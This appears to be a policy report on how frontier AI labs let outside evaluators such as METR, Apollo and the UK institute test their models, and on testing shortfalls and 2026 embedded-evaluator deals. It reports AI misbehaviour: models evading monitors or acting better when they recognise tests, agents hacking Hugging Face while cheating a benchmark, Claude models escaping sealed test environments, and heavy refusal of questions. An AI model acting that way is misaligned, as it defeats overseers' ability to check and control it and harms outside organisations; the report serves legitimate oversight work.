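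METR's outside judgement therefore depended partly on the lab's own evidence. METR also warned that future models might behave well only because training had taught them to evade monitoring. It wrote that ordinary pre-release testing could not rule this out, because doing so would take "deep access to internal systems".

### OpenAI's control over publication

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR understood informally that these teams would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could still have legally blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The summary of METR's work in OpenAI's system card does not mention the approval requirement.

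The nonprofit SecureBio also published its own account, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio wrote that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but that SecureBio kept control of its methods. The report includes an unflattering score for the model's biology safeguards. SecureBio measured that score after the limited release, however, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would have let SecureBio publish a similar finding from an earlier version.

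OpenAI's contract extracts suggest that evaluators may have to accept shallower testing if they want to publish freely. Under the extracts, evaluators need OpenAI's permission to publish results unless they tested a publicly released version. A version without safety training is normally never released, so an evaluator would need permission to publish results from it even after the ordinary model's launch.

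### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic let METR examine something different, which was its own argument that its models were safe enough. In its first report of this kind, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage human work in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October 2025, describes what METR received:

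- the full report, before Anthropic removed sensitive passages;
- a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams;
- samples of data from its alignment tests;
- the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds.

METR also interviewed key Anthropic employees and asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions the argument depended on. It asked, for instance, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list, and it had to take some of the company's claims on trust.

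Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions from the report. METR considered how much was missing, whether Anthropic's reasons were sound, whether the public's interest outweighed them, and whether the missing passages affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions reasonable. Such a review helps readers, who otherwise can't tell whether a redaction covers a trade secret or a serious problem. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also added a note to the public report saying it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4.

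METR's criticism also changed the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was overconfident about how far the model's written reasoning would reveal bad intentions.

The next two reviews made it easier to follow such changes. In March, METR (2026) published one review of Anthropic's original report on Claude Opus 4.6 and another of a revised version, and recommended that people read the first review. METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. It was particularly concerned that the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests.

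The third review, from May, was the most critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and too vague to provide much evidence, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

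This is good evidence that METR could publish criticism of Anthropic. Anthropic also kept working with METR, which reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that autumn. But the criticism was mild in that METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion all three times, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR called a model unsafe.

All three reviews also came after Anthropic had released the models. In March, METR admitted it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR would not have had that evidence before launch, when its opinion could have done the most to prevent harm.

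### Outside tests of Anthropic's models

Outsiders also tested newer Claude models, but less is public about these tests than about those of OpenAI's models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that METR's testing was consistent with its own view that the model was well below Anthropic's engineers at automated AI research. METR lists no separate report on that work, so readers have to rely mainly on Anthropic's one-sentence account.

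UK AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Opus 5, the model covered by Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026). The institute judged that the model could attack small company networks with weak security if it already had a way in, as quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *Claude Opus 5*. The arrangement was voluntary, and in September Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

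According to METR's *Updates*, Anthropic had meanwhile let a METR staff member spend three weeks in early 2026 testing some of the systems it uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. An Anthropic employee had proposed the project. In October, METR described a similar three-week exercise that it and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, carried out at OpenAI.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

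In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

Each lab chose tests it already used on its own products. Anthropic looked for flattery, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. OpenAI checked whether Claude put its developer's instructions above a user's, how well it resisted attempts to make it break its rules, how often it made up facts, and whether it schemed.

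Anthropic and OpenAI each published unflattering findings about the other's models. Anthropic raised concerns about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied with harmful requests, although it found o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models. OpenAI found that Claude avoided many false answers by declining to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of tests.

The access was shallow compared with what outside evaluators sometimes get. All the models were already on the market, and the labs mainly helped by relaxing some of the safeguards that would have interfered. A paying customer could have run many of the same tests. A rival brings expertise that few nonprofits can match, but it also has a commercial interest in the results. The two labs agreed to open their models to each other in the same exercise, so neither can be said to have matched the other.

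### Four labs in the Frontier Risk Report

The clearest convergence came in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same assessment by METR. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission, so it assessed each company's use of AI at a given time, whether or not a release was planned. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the month from 16 February.

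Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which confidential details could be made public, and then wrote the public report, released on 19 May. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access "unprecedented".

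The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small corrections and additions in response. This was a real improvement on its earlier agreements, some of which had required approval, but the companies kept considerable power in other ways:

- Any company could leave without METR disclosing it, until it had approved the use of its confidential information.
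- Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only if it thought the removal mattered a great deal to its conclusions.
- METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor central to the assessment.

METR openly said it made these choices because it needs good relationships with the labs. Companies could leave without the public knowing, so the four companies named are only those that stayed to the end. A fifth could have joined and then withdrawn because it disliked what METR found.

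### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta gave METR the same kind of access as the other two labs for the Frontier Risk Report, but less is known about how outsiders test their individual models. Much of what is known comes from evidence the Future of Life Institute collected on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark.

In its written policy, Meta committed only to involve external experts "where appropriate", but it then named eight outside organisations. METR's list has no separate evaluation of a Gemini or Muse model, so readers have to rely mainly on what Google and Meta chose to report.

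### Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers

METR says it has piloted risk assessments with Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but gives no date or model for Amazon's pilot. xAI has given METR free access to models, but METR doesn't list it as a risk assessment partner. METR lists Microsoft in neither group. Microsoft and xAI have May 2026 agreements with CAISI, though the announcement did not specify which models the institute would test. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI may have done more external testing with evaluators who have not published anything.

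METR published evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 in February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 in March, and further DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen in June, all without the developers' help. Outsiders can retrain an open model and inspect its internal states, which can be deeper access than any of the American labs offer. But they don't get the developer's internal test results or a chance to question its staff.

### The position in August 2026

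The table covers models from 2025 and 2026 and uses the Future of Life Institute's evidence for Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

| Lab | Outside testing of recent models | Deepest access reported | Who published | In the Frontier Risk Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before release: UK AISI on Claude Opus 5, METR on Mythos 5. After release: METR's reviews of risk reports | Full risk reports, internal evidence and staff interviews | Anthropic for the model tests; METR for its reviews | Yes |
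| OpenAI | Before release: METR, SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, UK AISI and four red-teaming firms on GPT-5.6 Sol | Model without safety training or filters; raw reasoning; workings of the safety monitor | OpenAI for all five named evaluators; METR (with approval) and SecureBio also published their own reports | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Before release: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Safety filters off | Google DeepMind | Yes |
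| Meta | Before release: Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and five others on Muse Spark | Model without safety training or filters | Not stated | Yes |
| Microsoft | CAISI agreement of May 2026; no model named | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Amazon | Pilot risk assessment with METR; no model named | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| xAI | CAISI agreement of May 2026; model access for METR | Not stated | Not stated | No |
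| DeepSeek and Alibaba | After release: METR, without the companies' involvement | Openly released models | METR | No |
| Z.ai | None commissioned before release | None | None | No |

### How far the labs converged

The four leading labs had clearly converged on having some external testing, and they even shared some evaluators. Apollo Research tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and METR worked with all four. Microsoft and xAI were moving toward external testing through CAISI.

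The labs only partly converged on how deep external testing went. OpenAI and Meta had both provided models without safety training, and all four labs had let METR read the raw reasoning of their internal models. But none had publicly reported letting an evaluator retrain a closed model or inspect its internal states. Access to the company itself varied more. Anthropic let METR question staff about a particular safety argument, read an internal critique of it and test monitoring systems from the inside. METR's list includes no equivalent review of another lab's risk report by August 2026.

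The labs had converged least on how freely outside evaluators could publish. In May, OpenAI accepted a public report that it had no right to approve, but a month later it required approval of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The May terms had applied to one project and had not become OpenAI's standard. Google DeepMind published outside findings on Gemini in its own words, and Meta did not disclose what its evaluators were allowed to publish. Anthropic had let METR criticise its risk reports publicly, but the company's latest system cards were still the main public source for METR's work on Mythos 5.

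### Where other labs moved first

Anthropic led on opening its risk reports to outside review and on letting METR test its internal monitoring. OpenAI led on several other practices. METR gave OpenAI a list of assumptions to confirm when it evaluated GPT-5, and later used a similar list with Anthropic. OpenAI also had outsiders review its methods for gpt-oss around the model's launch in August 2025. METR published its summary of that review on 23 October, five days before its first review of an Anthropic risk report. The two projects overlapped, so Anthropic may not have been responding to OpenAI, but OpenAI was certainly not copying the Anthropic review, which METR had not yet published.

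In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with evaluators, which showed the limits on the evaluators. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face. It was the first investigation of a real incident in METR's list. METR carried it out in partnership with OpenAI, though by then the company was under heavy pressure to explain what had happened.

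Meta was ahead of OpenAI on timing, because outsiders had finished testing Muse Spark before Meta's own staff used it widely.

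## Where testing commitments were missed, delayed or thinned

All four leading labs have at some point given outside testers less than they had promised, or less than a government believed they had promised. Sceptics call these cases free-riding, which is accurate only if the lab gained something, usually an earlier release, by doing less while its rivals did more. A lab can also fall short because practical arrangements break down, nobody yet knows how to run a good test, or the promise was unclear.

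### The models the UK institute did not get

After the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and AI companies had agreed to test new models before release. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was binding.

In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the UK institute a model before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. According to AI Safety Newsletter, Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." The UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced the institute's first published test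 results, which came from models that were already public.

Whether the three labs broke a promise depends on what they had agreed to. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that companies had accepted that governments should test models before release, and a government spokesperson called this "one of the key agreements companies signed up to", as China Daily reported. But the summit's published statement contained no such promise by the companies. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post from the comparison site AI Lab Watch, suggested that officials and journalists had read too much into that statement. It also asked why the labs had not explained what they had agreed to. Their silence let them keep the credit for a promise they may never have made.

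The gap has since mostly closed. By 2026, the UK institute was testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and Meta was using other outside testers. But the arrangement with the UK is still voluntary, so Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 that September.

### The argument that labs barely used outside evaluators

According to the AI Lab Watch post, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access to models since, although many people assumed it routinely saw them before release. The post added that other evaluators had also had little such access.

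The post also distinguished external red-teaming from external evaluation. In a typical red-teaming exercise, several experts each spend about 10 hours trying to get dangerous answers from a model. An evaluation team instead runs standardised tests that may have taken 10,000 hours to develop. A lab that hires a few red-teamers can truthfully claim to use external testing, although it learns much less about what the model can do than it would from an evaluation.

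Part of the post's argument was wrong because it overlooked outside testing of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its author apologised and corrected the post. Google had given outside groups access to a February 2024 version of the model for several weeks and let them turn the safety filters down or off. The groups designed their own methods, and some worked full time while others worked one to three days a week.

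Anthropic had said that working with METR required a lot of scientific and engineering support. A commenter who seems to have worked on METR's side confirmed some of this, saying that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models while METR needed a fast, reliable connection, and that both organisations kept changing the people responsible. But the commenter denied that sharing a model is hard in general, because once the system is in place "it's a button you click." Another commenter recalled hearing from someone at a lab that outside evaluators were very slow and far worse than the lab at drawing out its models' abilities.

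In a separate online discussion, an Anthropic employee argued that no third party could yet do a proper audit. A METR employee accepted that METR was short of staff and could not promise every lab thorough tests at short notice. But the METR employee thought labs' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle, and that Anthropic and others could do much more. For example, reviewing a lab's test plan takes far less of an evaluator's time than running the tests.

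Practical difficulties explain some of the missing tests in 2024, but probably not most. Google showed with Gemini 1.5 Pro that a large lab could give outsiders several weeks with an unfinished model. All four leading companies have since opened internal models to METR, so the argument that labs hardly use outside evaluators no longer applies to them. Many evaluators still get only a few days of access, however.

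### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the parliamentarians' letter

Google DeepMind was the only lab Politico's report portrayed favourably, but a year later it gave the UK institute a major model too late. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its usual report on safety tests. In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) quoted a spokesperson as saying that Google had tested the model before release and that more information was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether the UK or US institute had examined it.

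A short model card appeared 22 days after release. On 28 April, 34 days after release, Google added a 17-page document with details of specific tests. It mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

Google named some of the testers in August, after 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing it of breaking its Seoul commitments. It told TIME that they included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also confirmed that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after the release. Google did not say when the other three received it, so it is unclear whether their work came in time to affect the launch.

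The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name every outside tester and give the dates of their work. PauseAI, a campaign group, organised the letter, and its members lobbied their MPs by email to sign it, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. PauseAI's UK director told TIME that other companies had apparently broken their promises too, and that the group chose Google because DeepMind is based in London.

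Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK institute. In April, its head of product for Gemini had said that the March version was "experimental" and that a model card would follow once the model was ready for full release. That defence was weak because Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users and had said it wanted to get the model to more people "asap".

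The Seoul text required less on external testing than the letter implied. Companies had promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders took part in assessing risks, which does not clearly oblige them to name anyone or to let a government institute test a model before launch. Google's five months of unexplained silence are harder to reconcile with that promise than the late test is.

Other labs were late or brief with their safety reports in the same year. OpenAI published its report on the Deep Research tool 22 days after release. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by the end of August. These reporting lapses do not show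 that the labs skipped tests, but when a lab publishes late, outsiders cannot check before launch whether anyone independent has examined the model.

Google did better with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, when the same three organisations tested the model before release, though the public still had only Google's summary of their findings.

### Days instead of months

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models from months to days. Its report relied on eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called this "reckless". Both outlets attributed the change to competition. City AM mentioned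 Google, Meta and xAI, while TechBriefly stressed DeepSeek and other companies whose models anyone can download.

Some of OpenAI's testers also worked on checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice, according to The Decoder. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said automated tests had made the work more efficient and the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework.

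OpenAI's reply has some merit, since a lab that releases many smaller updates doesn't need six months for each, and a test that once took a specialist a week may now run overnight. But automation mainly helps with tests that already exist. It doesn't give an outside team time to study an unfamiliar model or to retrain it to see what it could do without its safety training. METR also reported having "relatively little time" with o3, which OpenAI released that April, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

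OpenAI later gave some testers much more time than others. In 2026, some had more than a month to attack GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, but SecureBio got only four of the five business days it had agreed on for GPT-6 Astra. This is the best-documented shortfall of 2026, because both the agreed time and the actual time are known. But it was only one day, and the more serious problem may be that the agreed time was so short.

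Anthropic did no better in 2025, when it gave outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than a week, so it is hard to see OpenAI's cuts as free-riding on a more patient Anthropic. If competition was the cause, it appears to have put pressure on both labs.

### Late for the company's own use

OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 were late in a different way, because they finished only after the company's staff had begun using the model widely. Any risk that a model might sabotage the company's work or help someone steal it begins with such internal use.

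METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came even later, after the models had gone on sale. Anthropic had not promised to have them finished sooner, so this did not breach its commitment.

### Findings that the public did not see

METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and later stressed that nobody should regard it as an audit. OpenAI had not let the evaluators retrain GPT-4 or test the final version. People outside the labs knew that a respected organisation had been involved, but METR had no right to tell them what it had found.

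By 2026, public reporting on external testing had improved unevenly. METR published its own account of GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's approval, but readers still relied mainly on one sentence from Anthropic to learn about METR's work on Mythos 5.

Restricting publication saves a lab hardly any time, so wanting to release sooner cannot explain the restrictions. Labs cite confidentiality, which is sometimes a valid reason, but the restrictions also protect them from bad publicity. These cases look more like labs matching a rival in name only.

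### How 16 companies scored on their White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked every company that had signed the 2023 commitments by July 2024, not just the individual cases that tend to attract attention because something went wrong. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company used external red-teaming. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents contained enough evidence, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

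The average score was 53%. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

| Company | Overall score | Score on red-teaming | Credit for external red-teaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | 67% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | No |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | No |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | Yes |

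The other ten companies ranged from 13% for Apple, which signed a year after the first group, to 53% for IBM.

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%, partly because those that made neither automatically got full marks. They averaged 64% for public reporting, 55% for research on social risks, 53% for sharing information, 35% each for red-teaming and work on society's greatest challenges, and 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Protecting models from theft came last, at 17% in the paper's summary and 23% in its results. The two figures differ because Palantir has no points on this commitment in one part of the paper and full marks in another.

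Eight of the 16 companies got credit for external red-teaming: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. But the standard was uneven. Cohere and Nvidia qualified by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a 2023 event. IBM hired an outside company to attack its model and Inflection commissioned experts, but both disclosed too little about the work to qualify. Wang and colleagues recorded no evidence of external red-teaming by Amazon, but elsewhere in the same table they noted that Amazon reported using it but didn't give the results.

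A zero often means poor disclosure, not necessarily a broken promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and the researchers deliberately ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A 1 doesn't guarantee serious testing either, because the indicator did not measure how long the testers had or how much they could see.

Competition alone does not explain the scores. The companies competing hardest to build the most capable models scored highest, while Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, which mostly sell software built on such models, got no points for red-teaming. The leading labs may have scored higher because they had more staff, more public scrutiny and more dangerous models. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. They did not compare companies' behaviour before and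 after signing, so they could not tell whether the commitments had changed it.

The scores cover documents available by the end of 2024. Since then, Microsoft has signed a testing agreement with the US institute and Amazon has piloted a risk assessment with METR, so their scores of zero for external red-teaming may be out of date.

### Which shortfalls look like free-riding

| Case | Type of shortfall | Case for free-riding | Other likely causes |
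|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, to April 2024 | No pre-release test by the UK institute | Moderate: Google gave access and they did not | Unclear promise; changing systems and contacts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | UK institute tested it too late | Moderate: Google wanted a fast launch | Disagreement over what counts as a release |
| OpenAI's tests, reported April 2025 | Too little time | Weak as free-riding, stronger as racing | Automated tests; more frequent releases |
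| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Too little time | Weak: OpenAI's testers also had only days | No agreed minimum |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Too late for internal use | Moderate: Meta's tests finished earlier | Promises that cover only public release |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Too little time | Unclear | Delays in preparing the model |
| Mythos 5, 2026 | Findings barely published | Weak: secrecy does not speed up a launch | Confidentiality; fear of bad publicity |

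The 2024 cases come closest to the pattern sceptics describe. Google DeepMind gave the institute access, while three rivals shared the good publicity from the summit without giving access. But the AI Lab Watch post described Google's sharing as minimal, so Google may have lost little and its rivals may have gained little time. There is no public evidence that testing by the institute would have delayed Claude 3 or any other model.

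By 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had at least one major model that outsiders tested briefly or late. This looked more like a general race than free-riding, since there was less caution to free-ride on. It is closer to the outcome in the two-lab example where neither lab tests properly. Either explanation is a problem for Anthropic's theory. If a leader's good practice puts pressure on rivals, the leader's own short tests reduce that pressure.

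### What would show that competition thins testing

The testers in the Financial Times report blamed competition. They were well placed to see its effects, but they could not know what OpenAI would have done without it. To find out, researchers would need to know when outsiders were due to receive each model, when they received it, when they finished testing and when the lab released it. Researchers would also need the level of access and the dates of rivals' launches.

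The difference between planned and actual testing time is especially useful. Suppose a lab usually gives evaluators 15 days, but gives them 6 for a model it launches just after a rival's. If the lab had always planned 6 days because the model was a minor update, competition may have had nothing to do with the shorter period. Competition is the more likely cause if the lab had planned 15 days and cut them to 6 in the week of the rival's launch, particularly if internal messages mention the rival.

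An unexpected launch would provide the best test, because labs could not have planned around it. DeepSeek's sudden success in early 2025 is one candidate. Researchers could compare models that were already in testing then with similar models from the months before, and check whether labs under less pressure from DeepSeek made the same cuts to testing.

The timing of short tests could also help distinguish the explanations. A free-riding lab would cut its testing when its rivals test more, since it can then gain the most time on them. In a general race, all the labs would cut testing when the race is close. If logistics were to blame, short tests would cluster around changes to a lab's systems or periods when evaluators were overbooked, regardless of what rivals were doing. If the promises were too vague, labs would start giving evaluators enough time once a contract specified the number of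 days.

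## The 2026 pledges to embed outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed outside evaluators, and by mid-November both had announced terms. The episode is a good test of Anthropic's theory because the two companies made much the same promise, and outsiders can compare the terms each then agreed to.

### The summer's incidents

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Tom's Guide, Claude models also reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and broke into outside organisations' systems. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face hack, but their three researchers had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers left much of the reading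 to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

### Two promises on one day

Amodei asked all frontier labs to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Anthropic also pledged that its own arrangement would be permanent and free from editorial control, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

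OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and their company-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal that it had.

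Altman was therefore promising much more than OpenAI had just tried. But OpenAI was already piloting embedded evaluation a month before Amodei's essay, so it cannot have gotten the idea only from Anthropic's pledge.

### Anthropic starts with Accenture

Anthropic named its first partner, Accenture, six days later. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behaved as intended. It described embedded evaluators as people with "access comparable to an employee's", who could watch training, follow the company's decisions and speak directly to staff.

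Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year. That is a large sum for a field made up mostly of small nonprofits, but an expectation is weaker than a commitment. Anthropic wrote of building capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture wrote more broadly of investing in AI safety, so it is unclear how much of the money would pay for people to examine Anthropic.

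### The dispute over publication

In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Reuters' follow-up, which CNA carried on 15 October as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, added that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

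This was awkward for Anthropic because Amodei had promised evaluators freedom from editorial control a month earlier, and the company then seems to have negotiated for some of that control anyway. It may have meant only to protect secrets, which his promise allowed. But a company's most valuable secrets can also be the best evidence of risk. If a model learned to cheat because of how its developer rewarded it in training, an evaluator cannot fully explain the cheating without describing the rewards.

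The labs also worried that evaluators might pass information to competitors. The fear is reasonable when the same few organisations work for several labs, but a lab could use it to justify asking for more control than it needs.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During the same period, OpenAI fired three employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

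OpenAI disputed this. It wrote that it was committed to embedding external assessors, was finalising contracts with them and would announce details in the coming weeks.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important. Much depends on what the three shared and whether anyone had authorised it. Either way, the dismissals probably made OpenAI's staff more cautious just as the company was preparing to bring in evaluators who need staff to speak candidly.

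### What METR asked for and what Anthropic gave

METR published proposed terms on 14 October. It wanted developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones quotes METR as wanting access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have" for assessments of whether models work against their developers. That access would include the code used in training.

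Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, so METR probably wrote its proposal knowing roughly what one lab would accept. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools about equal to those of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the main terms of the announcement. Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details.

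METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

The six evaluators signed binding agreements, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the evaluators' work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withheld details of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but said it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

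METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

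### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needed. These include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible.

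Apollo's assessment is the best documented. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. It will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

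Apollo plans two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. For the training report, OpenAI will provide data, test results and versions of models from different stages of training, along with the computing power for Apollo to run its own tests.

METR's main assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by receiving rewards for good results. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to conduct this work, and described a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, as preliminarily agreed. Both assessments may therefore have been less settled in November than Apollo's pilot.

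Transluce's assessment lasts six weeks. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI must approve in advance which models, safety documents and researchers Transluce can access. Goodfire, whose work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, also plans to publish findings.

### How the terms compare

The table sets METR's work at Anthropic beside Apollo's and METR's at OpenAI, using the announcements and the press reports that quote them.

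| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Six | Not stated |
| Duration | No end date reported; Amodei promised permanence | Four months | First phase covers one training run |
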